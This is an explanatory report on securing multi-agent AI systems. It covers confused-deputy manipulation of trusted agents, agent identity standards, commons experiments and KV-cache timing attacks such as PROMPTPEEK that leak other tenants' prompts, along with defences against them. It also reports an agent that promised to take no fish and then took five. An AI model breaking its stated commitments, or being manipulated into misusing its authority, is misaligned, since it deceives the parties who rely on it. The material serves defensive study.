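These checks are meant to prevent the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone tricks a trusted program into using its authority on their behalf. The booking tool is at risk because it can alter every company's bookings. Suppose the broker's agent asks it to cancel a booking that belongs to the customs filer. A badly designed tool confirms that the broker is a customer and that the booking exists, then uses its own authority to cancel the booking, even though the broker had no right to cancel it.

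With the token from the example, the tool would reject the cancellation because the token permits only one new booking for the broker. Even if the token allowed cancellations, the tool should check that the company named in it owns the booking. In effect, the tool acts with the broker's authority instead of its own.

Naming the recipient in each token prevents a related attack. Suppose a criminal has taken over the records store, which receives a token with each of the broker's queries. If those tokens worked everywhere, the criminal could use them at the booking tool to order trucks in the broker's name. The booking tool should reject any token marked for the records store.

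Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on proxy servers, which connect agents to another company's service. A malicious client can exploit a badly configured proxy to obtain authorisation without the user's proper consent. The July version deprecated one of the registration methods involved, but the guide warns that the attack still applies to proxy servers.

An agent can also be the confused deputy. Guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, as reported by TechInformed, describes how someone with few permissions can manipulate a trusted agent into doing what they could not do directly. Because the agent acts under its own identity, its actions may look legitimate in the log.

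Tokens are less effective against manipulation. If text from a carrier persuades the broker's agent to choose that carrier over a cheaper one, the token still allows the agent to book one truck for up to $2,000. Its limits do stop the agent from booking ten trucks or cancelling a rival's booking. Preventing the manipulation itself is harder and involves checking content.

### NIST's ten design tenets

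NIST set out ten principles for agent identity on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a post by Harold Booth and three co-authors. The project began that February with a concept paper. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked basic questions, such as how a company should identify agents and what information an identity needs to include. NIST received more than 600 responses.

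Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets' combined requirements. The table groups these requirements and applies them to the truck booking.

| Requirement | In the booking |
|---|---|
| Each agent has an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for | Agent 17 has its own identifier and key |
| Others can trace the agent to whoever launched it | Records link agent 17 to the dispatcher and the broker |
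| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | The token covers one truck, lasts five minutes and can end sooner |
| People become involved when the stakes rise | The dispatcher approves $2,000, but a $50,000 booking needs a manager |
| What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | The model can propose a cancellation, but code outside it refuses |
| Tampering with the record of actions leaves evidence, and the agent cannot alter the record | The log sits outside the agent's environment |

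Biometric Update stresses that the tenets work in combination. Stopping a confused deputy, for example, requires delegation, least privilege, separation of policy from the agent's own decisions, and access checks that always give the same answer to the same request. If the broker's token named the dispatcher but allowed every action, an attacker could still misuse it. A narrow token would also offer little protection if a language model decided whether each request complied, because the attacker could try to persuade the model to approve a forbidden request.

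NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. For example, it notes in its August post that work on giving consumers' agents credentials bound to their owners is still at an early stage, and that companies struggle to tell an agent from a human customer when the two share a password. NIST plans to test available products and publish a practical guide with example systems.

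The project's original scope is also limited. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's account of the concept paper, says the project did not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, although later stages might. A company can apply most of the tenets to its own agents and those of partners it knows, but they are less complete for a broker whose agent receives a message from an unfamiliar carrier. Reid and colleagues also list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that their recommended controls depend on.

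### Identifying an unfamiliar agent

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare training an agent to behave well with training drivers. They argue that just as trained drivers also need traffic lights and number plates, agents also need shared systems for establishing who is responsible for them, shaping their interactions and dealing with harm.

*Attribution* means linking actions and other information to a particular agent, its user or another responsible party. It begins with *identity binding*, which means verifying the identity of a person or company, then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. If the unfamiliar carrier's agent accepts a job and no truck arrives, the broker knows whom to pursue. The link could also help show in court that the agent made a contract on the carrier's behalf, and it makes posing as 50 independent carriers harder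 for one person.

The carrier's identity can stay private. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for legal action, or the broker might learn only that a verified person is responsible. The parties must then agree on who holds the information and when to release it.

*Certification* covers claims about an agent, such as what data it collects, which tools it can use and how much autonomy it has. A certifier would make or verify these claims and withdraw them when they stopped being true. Chan and colleagues apply certification to an *agent instance*, meaning the model together with a particular user's tools, memory and history. Two carriers can run the same model with very different permissions, so a certificate for the model alone would not show whether either carrier's agent could sign contracts.

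An *agent ID* would identify the instance and hold its certificates. The broker's agent could then refuse to deal with agents that lacked certain safeguards, much as a web browser warns users about insecure sites. A2A's cards provide part of this, but a card is the carrier's description of its own agent, and a digital signature can prove only that the carrier wrote it. Certification is supposed to establish whether the description is accurate.

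Chan and colleagues also discuss the weaknesses. Logging in to a website may link an action only to an anonymous account, and people can strip identity information from a file. Agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, so the first few companies to adopt them gain little. But *rollbacks*, which help a company undo an agent's actions, benefit it immediately even if nobody else has them. The paper is a research agenda and does not test how well these systems would work, so its case rests on reasoning and comparisons with existing institutions.

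### One deadline, two meanings

The main objection to common interfaces is that two operators can agree on every detail of a message's format and still disagree about what it means. Suppose the warehouse's agent asks the broker's for a truck with a delivery deadline of 17:00 on 14 March. The warehouse means that the container must be unloaded by then, because that is when the crew goes home. The broker's agent thinks the truck only has to reach the gate by 17:00, so it books one that will arrive at 16:45, which is too late because unloading takes two hours.

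The schema accepts the message and the token is valid. The truck arrives early by the broker's reading of the message, but the crew leaves before unloading the container. Each company's logs show that its agent did what it had agreed to do.

A better schema can remove some ambiguities. If the broker were in Sydney and the warehouse in Perth, a bare "17:00" in March could refer to two moments three hours apart. The schema could prevent this by requiring a time zone, but no rule about time formats can show which event a time refers to.

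Supporters of common interfaces propose shared vocabularies. Companies could replace "delivery deadline" with two fields, "arrive at gate by" and "finish unloading by", and publish a definition of each. The Incoterms, standard contract rules from the International Chamber of Commerce, already make this distinction in international trade. Under "delivered at place", the seller has delivered once the goods arrive ready for unloading, while under "delivered at place unloaded", the goods must be off the vehicle. The choice of term determines who bears the cost and risk of unloading.

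Vocabularies take time to negotiate and cannot prevent every misunderstanding. An agent may also guess what to put in a field from its name instead of checking the definition. The companies can therefore add a confirmation step before anyone is committed. MCP supports this by letting a tool reply that it needs more information, after which the client repeats the request with the answer. The booking tool could ask whether 17:00 refers to arrival or unloading. If the broker's agent did not know, it would have to ask the warehouse.

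The confirmation should describe the consequences concretely. "Delivery deadline 17:00, confirmed" would only repeat the ambiguity. With "The truck arrives at 16:45 and unloading finishes at about 18:45", the warehouse's agent can check the times against its staff roster and decline before the broker pays. This check is most reliable in ordinary code, because both agents may run on the same model and could make the same mistake.

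Chan and colleagues propose related infrastructure: communication protocols for joint work, and *commitment devices*, which enforce agreements between agents. A commitment device could hold the carrier to its promise, but the companies must first agree on what the promise means, or the device will enforce the wrong one. Confirmation also takes time, and a truck that is free at 9:00 may be gone by 9:10. Companies will probably want confirmation mainly for bookings that are expensive or hard to undo.

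## The case for rules on the shared environment as a whole

Suppose 40 brokers have each confirmed a truck for the same gate at 14:00. Every agent has done its job and every message is correct, but the trucks will queue for hours. A confirmation step would not reveal the problem, because it only settles what a single booking means. Supporters of rules on the shared environment want someone to be responsible for outcomes like this, which no operator can foresee from its own records.

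Reid and colleagues describe several such outcomes. Agents can use up a resource that they all need, move together in response to the same signal, or settle on high prices without agreeing to. They argue that voluntary restraint is a poor remedy because operators whose agents hold back soon lose out to those whose agents do not. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same kind of overuse for computing budgets and bandwidth. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research, covered conflict, collusion and poor coordination between agents in its 2025 report on multi-agent risks. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites that report for the warning that tests of individual agents can miss these failures.

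Accurate information can even slow agents down. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. One server could process six jobs a round and the other two. In one test, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna received a shared report of how many requests each server had accepted and refused. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose the larger server. The ten it refused then all switched to the smaller one, and the eight refused there all went back to the larger one. After three rounds, each group had completed 14 jobs, although the servers could have processed all 16 in two. The agents finished sooner when the researchers hid the report.

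In another test, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number, with no instruction on how to use it. With two of the models, this spread the requests across both servers and increased the number of completed jobs. The remedy is simple, but it requires someone who can assign different numbers to every company's agents.

### An agreement and the means to enforce it

Where several operators share a framework, Reid and colleagues would use its agreement layer to require them to limit their agents' use of a resource, report incidents, share monitoring data and take part in joint tests. The infrastructure layer can enforce some of these terms automatically. For example, if the agreement gave the broker a quota of calls, the booking tool would reject any calls above it.

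An agreement alone depends on agents keeping their operators' promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes a fishing game in which agents announced their catches before making them. In one round, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would take no fish, then took five because it reasoned that the lake could sustain the loss. Infrastructure alone is also insufficient. The booking tool can refuse a call, but it takes a contract to oblige the broker to disclose which model it uses or to pay for a warehouse's idle crew.

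### A stock that doubles

Some shared resources renew themselves only if their users leave enough behind. Suppose five agents share a stock of 100 units. In each round they take what they want, and the remainder doubles, up to a maximum of 100. If each agent takes 10, they leave 50, which doubles back to 100, so they can continue indefinitely.

If each takes 12, they leave 40, which doubles to 80 for the second round. They take another 60 and leave 20, which doubles to 40. In the third round they try to take 60, but only 40 remain, so they exhaust the stock. They have taken 160 units in all, whereas a group taking 10 each would have taken 600 over 12 rounds.

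Each agent still has an incentive to take 12. If only one does, the group leaves 48 and the next round starts with 96. To restore the stock to 100, the group must then take 46 instead of 50, or 0.8 less each. All five agents give up that 0.8, but only the greedy one gained 2 units first.

A fixed quota does not fully solve the problem. Even if every agent goes back to taking exactly 10 after this single lapse, the stock falls from 96 to 92, 84, 68 and 36, and runs out in the sixth round. The safe total is half the current stock, so somebody has to measure the stock and lower the quotas when it drops.

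### GovSim and later experiments

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models in almost exactly this situation. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents shared a lake, a pasture or a river that their factories polluted. Each month the agents privately chose how much to take, saw what the others had taken and discussed it. The remaining stock then doubled, up to a maximum of 100, but if it fell below 5, it was permanently lost. A run succeeded if the stock lasted 12 months.

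Of the 13 models in the main results, eight never succeeded. The best, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53.3% of runs. That fell to 33.3% when the researchers added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit. Discussion reduced overuse by 21%, and the stock lasted longer when the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports a similar experiment that included newer models. Four agents drew on a pool of $120 that doubled in the same way. When the agents had equal powers, five of the six models in the main results sustained the pool in every run. One of the five was GPT-4o, which had done so only about half the time in GovSim, so some of the improvement probably comes from differences in the game. In Borah's game, each agent's score included an equal share of the value left in the pool each round. Taking another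 $3 therefore added 1 point to an agent's score and removed 0.75, so agents had little incentive to take more.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) modified GovSim's lake scenario so that each of the five agents needed seven units of fish a round. The eight models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Groups with no power to make rules got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs when fish were plentiful, but in only 5% when there was just enough for everyone.

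Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found a similar divide with a shared energy reserve. Four copies of a model each had instructions to keep their own electricity running and could not communicate. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all sustained the reserve as long as total demand did not exceed its maximum rate of renewal. When demand exceeded that rate by 10% or 20%, all three overdrew the reserve, leaving less for themselves later. The researchers calculated that the agents could have sustained it even at those levels of demand.

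Scarcity therefore seems to matter at least as much as a model's age. None of these experiments used the strongest models now available, and no company had money at stake. But the results suggest that an operator cannot assume its agents will conserve a shared resource when it is scarce just because they did so when it was plentiful.

### Dividing 1,000 calls a minute

The booking tool is an easier case than the lake because its full capacity returns every minute, no matter what the agents did the minute before. Reid and colleagues suggest quotas, rationing or prices, all of which take the decision about how much to use away from the agents.

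The simplest quota gives each of the three companies a fixed 333 calls a minute. Under a lending scheme, each company still has first claim on 333, but the tool lends any unused calls to the others. The table lists calls per minute under each scheme for the broker, the warehouse and the customs filer, in that order.

| Situation | Calls requested | Served with fixed shares | Served with lending |
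|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 300, 300, 300 | 300, 300, 300 | 300, 300, 300 |
| Broker's agent retries after an error | 900, 300, 300 | 333, 300, 300 | 400, 300, 300 |
| Broker is busy, the others are quiet | 700, 50, 50 | 333, 50, 50 | 700, 50, 50 |
| Everyone is busy | 500, 500, 500 | 333, 333, 333 | 333, 333, 333 |

Both schemes protect the warehouse and the customs filer from the broker's error. Lending is much better when demand is uneven, as in the third row, where the tool serves 800 calls instead of 433. But the warehouse may suddenly need its share back, for instance because a ship has arrived early. This is manageable when calls take a fraction of a second, because the tool can lend capacity for one second at a time. It is harder when a company has borrowed processors for a six-hour job.

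Either scheme also depends on knowing which accounts belong to the same company. If the broker opened a second account, the tool would divide its capacity into four shares of 250 calls, and the broker would have first claim on 500. On a busy day the other two companies would get only 250 each, less than their usual 300. Linking each account to a verified company would prevent this.

Charging for borrowed calls would discourage waste. At 10 cents each, the 67 extra calls a minute in the second row would cost the broker about $400 an hour, which would probably lead someone to investigate. But prices favour companies with more money, and they have no immediate effect on an agent whose instructions do not mention cost.

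Making agents more sophisticated may not solve the problem by itself. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. When it could serve fewer than about half of them, agents that adapted to experience overloaded it more often than agents acting at random. The models were tiny by current standards, and the random agents had an advantage because they tried to use the resource at a rate matched to its capacity, which the other agents did not know. The experiment is therefore better evidence for building the capacity limit into the rules than for using less capable agents.

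### Delays, circuit breakers and the Flash Crash

Quotas limit how much each agent does, but agents can all act at once without exceeding them. Reid and colleagues describe how this could destabilise a market. If a freight carrier cuts its rate by $50, every broker's agent might switch to it within seconds. The carrier then runs short of trucks and raises its rate, so all the agents leave for the next cheapest carrier, which soon has the same problem.

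One remedy is a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. This slows the cycle and gives carriers and regulators time to respond. But if every agent waits the same time, the transactions will still arrive together. Varying the delay would probably spread them out, as different numbers did in the server experiment.

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically slows or halts activity when a measurement passes a set limit. Reid and colleagues recommend responding in steps. The booking tool, for example, might first slow repeated calls, then limit every company's rate, and pause all bookings only if demand kept rising. They also recommend keeping the exact triggers secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them.

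Stock exchanges have used such pauses for decades. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged, erasing about $1 trillion in value, then largely recovered, all in under an hour. Reid and colleagues note that automated trading was among the suspected causes. According to the US market regulators' joint report, prices in an important futures contract steadied after an exchange automatically paused trading in it for five seconds.

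Part of the lesson of 2010 still applies, although the trading programs were not language models. Programs that react to one another can turn a disturbance into a collapse faster than people can intervene, and a short pause can break the cycle. The exchange's control may not carry over, however. The exchange could stop all trading in its own contract, but agents that book trucks through several competing tools can move to another tool when one pauses. Reid and colleagues say that nobody has yet assembled the means to coordinate a halt across such platforms. A pause can also do more harm in freight than in trading, because a container of medicine may be waiting for its customs declaration.

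### High prices without an agreement

Some collective failures benefit the operators at their customers' expense. Suppose two carriers each charge $2,000 for a trip that costs them $1,800, and they split 100 loads a day equally, so each earns $10,000 a day. If one carrier cuts its price to $1,950 and the other takes a day to notice, the carrier that cut its price wins all 100 loads and earns $15,000 that day. But if the rival's pricing agent matches the cut within a minute, each carrier still has 50 loads and earns only $7,500.

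Each agent can learn from this that cutting prices does not pay. It may also learn that the other agent tends to follow its price increases. At $2,100, each carrier gets 50 loads and earns $15,000.

This is *tacit collusion*, in which sellers keep prices high by learning how their rivals respond, without communicating. Isolating the two agents or improving their message format would not prevent it, since they never connect. The carriers also have little reason to report it.

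Some of the evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany. As Reid and colleagues report, Assad and co-authors found that margins in local markets with two or three stations rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing software, which is equivalent to a rise from 10 cents a litre to about 13.6 cents. Margins rose only where all the stations had adopted the software, which suggests that it weakened competition rather than just helping each station manage its costs. Assad and co-authors had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, and the result depends on that inference.

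This software was not based on language models either. The mechanism should carry over, because it needs only sellers that can see each other's prices and respond quickly, and Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language-model agents also reached high prices. The size of the effect may differ, because petrol is much the same everywhere and stations display their prices, whereas carriers' loads vary and they often quote privately.

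Reid and colleagues propose monitoring the whole population of agents for signs of collusion, such as price rises that closely follow one another. A marketplace could do this because it has access to every seller's prices. It should investigate such a pattern but not treat it as proof, since a jump in diesel prices could also lead every carrier to raise its rates on the same morning.

### Logs that investigators can join

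An investigator who suspects collusion, or wants to know why the booking tool was overloaded, needs records from several companies. Reid and colleagues propose that each operator keep its own log and sign each part of it. A shared identity system would link the entries to particular agents and companies. A signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a key can make but anyone can check.

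Suppose the booking tool's log shows 900 calls from the broker's agent in one minute, and the broker's own log shows 300. The signatures prevent either company from secretly changing its figure later, but they do not establish which figure is right. The investigator might compare the two logs and find that the broker's software had sent each call three times and recorded it once, which neither company could easily have discovered alone.

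### Central control and self-government

The first objection to shared control is the loss of privacy. Counting calls gives the booking tool's provider little new information, but monitoring for collusion is more intrusive. Reid and colleagues would require operators to review their agents' written reasoning and send monitoring data to the shared framework. A carrier might have to reveal its lowest acceptable price to an organisation that also serves its rivals. Less intrusive methods may be enough for some purposes. In a 2025 trial organised by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

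Central control also creates a single point of failure. If the booking tool miscounts its calls and triggers its circuit breaker, all three companies stop working at once. The controller might also abuse its position. In one version of Borah's game, one agent chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, and could take everything left. Groups running on GPT-5 sustained the pool in every run when all agents were equal, but never under this arrangement. A provider that ran both the booking tool and its own freight agent would have some of the same advantages, which is a good reason to keep the two roles separate.

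The political scientist Elinor Ostrom offered an alternative to control by an outside authority. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied grazing land, forests and irrigation systems, including some that their users had managed successfully for centuries. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' summary, she found that communities can sustain shared resources through monitoring, penalties that increase with repeated or serious offences, and governance at several levels.

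For the booking tool, this might mean the three companies jointly choose the monitor and write the rules. The penalty could be slower service for a first offence, a smaller quota for a second, and suspension as a last resort. This would reduce the risk of abuse by the provider, but it would be hard to combine with secret triggers, since the companies would know the rules they wrote. They could perhaps publish the rules and penalties and let an independent auditor set the exact trigger levels.

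Ostrom's users were often neighbours who could watch one another and expected to remain neighbours. The broker may not know who runs a given agent, and that agent may be running on a different model next week. Penalties also have to fall on the operator because, as Reid and colleagues observe, an AI agent faces no real consequences for breaking the rules.

Rehm tested self-government by letting the agents propose rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The simulation enforced any rule that won a majority. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75.0%, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%. Under the same shortage, nobody starved in 27.5% of runs when groups started with a reserve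 of 100 units, mostly because they voted to share it out. Spare capacity would also help the freight companies. If they regularly need 1,500 calls a minute from a tool that can handle 1,000, better rules can spread the shortage more fairly, but somebody still has to book fewer calls or pay for a larger tool.

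## Does isolation hold on shared computing hardware, and what does it cost?

Capacity is also expensive on the machines that run language models, and providers save it by reusing work from one request in later ones. The broker, the warehouse and the customs filer may run their agents in separate virtual machines, but all three send text to the same hosted model. Only the provider's software separates their requests there, and reusing work between them can weaken that separation.

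### Why response times can leak a prompt

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token in a prompt, it calculates sets of numbers called keys and values. Roughly, the keys help the model find the earlier tokens that matter, and the values hold the information it takes from them. The server stores both in a *key-value cache*, usually in the memory of a GPU, the chip that does most of the model's calculations. Without the cache, it would have to recalculate them for the whole text each time it added a token to the reply.

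A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a server can compute them once for two prompts that start with the same 2,000 tokens. If the first token differs, the server can reuse nothing, even if the other 1,999 are identical.

Many prompts start the same way because an application usually puts its instructions and tool descriptions ahead of the user's request. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured the time saved on an NVIDIA A100 GPU by storing the results of processing this shared opening. With an opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token of the reply took 149.6 milliseconds when the server processed the opening and 32.8 milliseconds when it reused stored results.

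Customers can measure this difference too. If all tenants share one cache, an unusually fast reply to a new prompt suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Ordinary access controls don't prevent this, because the customer never reads the cache, only the reply to its own request. Addagada found an even larger gap on an Apple computer with different serving software (1,861 milliseconds versus 173), so the leak seems to come from cache reuse rather than a flaw in one product.

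Some serving programs reuse results only in blocks of 16 tokens, which makes free prose much harder for an outsider to reconstruct. Addagada argues that this does little to protect forms, where the outsider may already know everything except one field. A customs declaration with standard wording and a confidential importer would be a typical case.

A provider can also store results without sharing them between customers. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek among the companies that reuse stored results when prompts begin with the same text. That alone does not show that one customer can detect another's prompts, which depends on whether each company shares stored results between customers.

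### PROMPTPEEK and the effect of a busy server

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) showed that response times could reveal private prompts, including the hidden instructions that companies give their models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented an attack called PROMPTPEEK in *I Know What You Asked*, a paper at the peer-reviewed security conference NDSS. They tested it on SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, with a cache that all users shared. The attacker had only an ordinary customer's access to the server.

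According to Chu and colleagues' summary, PROMPTPEEK recovered a user's input 99% of the time, the template around it 98% of the time and a whole prompt 95% of the time. It needed 148 to 306 requests per token. At that rate, a 500-token prompt would take 74,000 to 153,000 requests, which a provider monitoring its traffic would have a good chance of noticing, but a short confidential field would take far fewer.

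The attack also became less effective on a crowded server. Wu and colleagues tested it with up to 1,000 simultaneous users, and the amount of text it recovered began to fall at about 200. With that many users, the GPU ran short of memory and deleted stored results sooner.

Load has a second effect, which appears much earlier. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured it on a live server with real users. The server ran a model with 8 billion parameters on vLLM, another open-source serving program. The ratio of the average time saved by the cache to the normal variation in response times was 0.78 when the experiment added no traffic, but only 0.21 when two programs sent requests in the background. Adding more of these programs made no clear further difference.

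The cache still saved time under load, but other delays obscured the saving. Suppose stored results save 100 milliseconds. That saving is fairly easy to detect if response times typically vary by 130 milliseconds (a saving-to-variation ratio of 0.77), but hard to detect from a single measurement if they vary by 475 milliseconds (a ratio of 0.21).

In a longer experiment, Abu Bakar randomly paired replies that used stored results with replies that did not. With no added traffic, the reply that used stored results was faster 65% of the time. This fell to 53%, barely better than chance, when added requests overlapped with about 61% of the measurement time, but rose to 57% when they overlapped almost constantly. Intermittent traffic may cause more variation than steady traffic, but the study could not establish the cause.

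Abu Bakar warns against treating server load as a defence, because an attacker can recover some of the lost accuracy by repeating measurements, and traffic falls at night. The study is an unreviewed preprint about one model on one type of GPU, and its tests with SGLang were inconclusive. Still, it shows that attack success rates measured on a quiet server may overstate the risk on a busy one. A provider that tests only at its busiest hour could underestimate the risk at quieter times.

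### What separate caches cost

The simplest defence is to give each tenant its own cache. Suppose ten tenants each send ten requests, and every request begins with the same 2,000 tokens, followed by 500 tokens of its own.

| Arrangement | Common tokens processed | Unique tokens processed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared cache | 2,000 | 50,000 | 52,000 |
| Separate cache for each tenant | 20,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 |
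| No reuse between requests | 200,000 | 50,000 | 250,000 |

Separate caches require 35% more processing than full sharing, but 72% less than no reuse. These figures assume that every token takes the same amount of processing and that the server never deletes a stored result.

The amount of computation that isolation adds depends heavily on the number of requests per tenant. If the same 100 requests came from 100 different tenants, separate caches would save nothing, and the total would be 250,000 tokens, almost five times the total with sharing. If ten tenants sent 1,000 requests each, separate caches would add only 0.4%. Isolation therefore adds little computation for companies that use a model all day, but a lot for occasional users of a common application.

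Real workloads vary just as widely. In one collection of long conversations, Chu and colleagues found a reuse rate of 31% within each user's requests and 9% between users. In a collection of task prompts, they found 0% within users and 63% between them. Giving each user a separate cache would therefore preserve most of the benefit of reuse for the conversations but none for the task prompts.

The same team found that separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a model with 13 billion parameters, and by 8.3% to 38.9% for one with 70 billion. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) measured an increase of 44% to 46% for a 14-billion-parameter model, and found that the delay depended on how busy the server was. When 64 tenants used the same long prompt opening at 8 requests a second, the first token took 88 milliseconds with separate caches and 86 with a shared one. At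 16 requests a second, close to the server's limit, the extra processing created a queue, and the first token took 1,858 milliseconds with separate caches and 542 with a shared one.

Three newer defences are designed to avoid this cost. All three papers are unreviewed preprints, and each defence depends on different assumptions.

### Sharing only what looks harmless

SafeKV, a system by Chu and colleagues, treats every new cache entry as private and shares it with other tenants only after checking it for sensitive text. The first check looks for fixed patterns such as email addresses. A small language model then examines the text, and if the result is inconclusive, the main model reviews the text together with the recent conversation. A separate monitor can make a shared entry private again if people use it suspiciously.

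The team calculates the risk of a leak by multiplying the rates at which the three checks miss sensitive text, with each rate measured only on text that got past the previous check. If those rates were 60%, 5% and 10%, 0.3% of sensitive entries would be shared by mistake. But the third check runs only when the second is unsure, so it cannot correct the second check's confident mistakes.

SafeKV prevented attackers from reliably detecting sensitive entries in more than 94% of cases on average. Compared with separate caches, it reduced the extra delay by up to 40.58% and increased the number of requests the server could handle by up to 2.66 times. However, the paper describes the monitor's warning sign as an unusually wide spread of users in one passage and an unusually narrow spread in another.

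The classifier is a bigger concern for the freight companies, because Chu and colleagues tested it mainly on personal information, such as names and identity numbers. "Accept $1,900 from carrier B" contains no personal information, but the broker would not want carrier A to learn it. An operator can add its own patterns for such text if it can describe that text in advance.

### Tying stored results to a tenant's identity

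KVGov, Addagada's proposal, works without having to recognise secrets. A server finds stored results by calculating a lookup key from the text. KVGov adds a *salt* to this calculation, a value derived from the tenant's identity and a secret that only the server holds. If the broker and the warehouse send identical prompts, they get different lookup keys, so neither can find the other's results. vLLM already has a setting that works this way.

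The argument for KVGov's security assumes that the secret stays secret, that two different inputs practically never produce the same lookup key, and that the server knows which tenant sent each request. Addagada reports that no attack succeeded in 1,000 simulated trials, but acknowledges that this follows from the design of the simulation. The tests on real hardware confirmed the leak but did not confirm that KVGov prevents it. KVGov does not cover *semantic caches*, which return a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an earlier one. A salt cannot make two similar questions less similar, so the provider would have to divide these caches between tenants.

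Calculating a salted key takes about a millionth of a second longer than calculating an ordinary one. The main drawback is the loss of sharing, as with separate caches. Addagada suggests avoiding most of this loss by adding the salt only where the prompts start to differ. In the example with ten tenants, the server would process the common opening once and keep the rest private, for a total of 52,000 tokens. For a prompt with 2,000 common tokens and 119 private ones, Addagada estimates by extrapolation that this would preserve 93% of the time saved by full sharing. Somebody would still have to decide where the private part begins. If the opening contained the broker's own negotiating instructions, it would be private from the first word.

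The server may also mistake several customers for one tenant. Many companies reach a hosted model through a gateway, a service that forwards requests from many customers to the model's provider. According to a summary by Promptfoo, which catalogues AI security research, the study *KeyPooling* found that gateways can combine separate customers into one identity. The researchers observed reuse between customers in five gateway set-ups that they had deliberately configured to combine customers. If the three freight companies bought access through such a gateway, the provider could treat them as one tenant even if it isolated every account perfectly.

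### Delaying replies to hide the reuse

Mirage keeps one shared cache but hides the time it saves from anyone who appears to be probing it. Yan and Zhang reason that an attacker has to try many continuations of the same sensitive opening, whereas an ordinary user tries few. Mirage therefore counts the continuations from each user. It replies to the first at full speed, but if others follow quickly, it delays those replies so that they take as long as they would without the cache. It delays the whole reply by the same amount, because delaying only the first token would leave clues in the spacing of the rest. The GPU can work on other requests during the delay.

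In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, a normal first request for a sensitive record took 150 milliseconds with the defence and 149 without it. During an attack, the same request took 418 milliseconds.

The mathematical proof limits how much an attacker can learn from each delayed reply, and it depends on three assumptions:

- Mirage recognises the opening as sensitive, counts every guess against that opening, and has already started delaying replies.
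- Once the time to the first token is known, the spacing of the later tokens reveals nothing more about the cache.
- Delayed replies and replies that genuinely use no stored results have almost the same distribution of times to the first token.

Yan and Zhang checked the third assumption by training a classifier to distinguish the two types of reply from the time to the first token. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. From this they calculate a remaining leak of about 0.06 bits per request (2 × 0.53 − 1). But on their largest model, a classifier that used only the spacing of the later tokens scored 0.63, which the same formula would convert to 0.26 bits, over four times as much. Part of that may be noise, but the second assumption is less secure on that model than the 0.06-bit figure suggests.

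Mirage also has to tell its users apart. If they all share one count, many legitimate users of a popular record look like an attack. In a test with a shared count, Mirage delayed 93% of legitimate requests, which took 87 milliseconds instead of 25. Giving each user a separate count removed the delays in a simulation, but someone with several verified accounts could get a new allowance with each one. The booking tool's quotas had the same weakness.

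Yan and Zhang compared most of these defences on the same equipment. The table gives the highest success rate across three attacks and three models, and the time to the first token when 64 tenants shared a sensitive opening on a nearly full server.

| Defence | Highest attack success | Time to first token | Main condition for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 542 ms | |
| Separate caches | 1.0% | 1,858 ms | The server knows which tenant sent each request |
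| Salted lookup keys | 0.0% | Not reported | The same, and the salt stays secret |
| SafeKV | 2.0% | 1,777 ms | The classifier recognises sensitive text |
| Mirage | 0.4% | 611 ms | The three assumptions above |

The row for salted keys refers to a method similar to KVGov, which the researchers did not test. They designed Mirage themselves, and a sensitive opening that all tenants share is the worst case for isolation. The four defences differ little in security, but separate caches and salted keys have simpler conditions, which a provider can check without predicting how an attacker will behave. These two are the safer default until independent researchers have tested Mirage, at least where the server has capacity to spare.

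### Dividing a GPU

All of these defences rely on the hardware being secure. Yan and Zhang, for example, assume a secure operating system and exclude leaks from the chips. The defences therefore leave open what happens when tenants run their own models on the same GPU.

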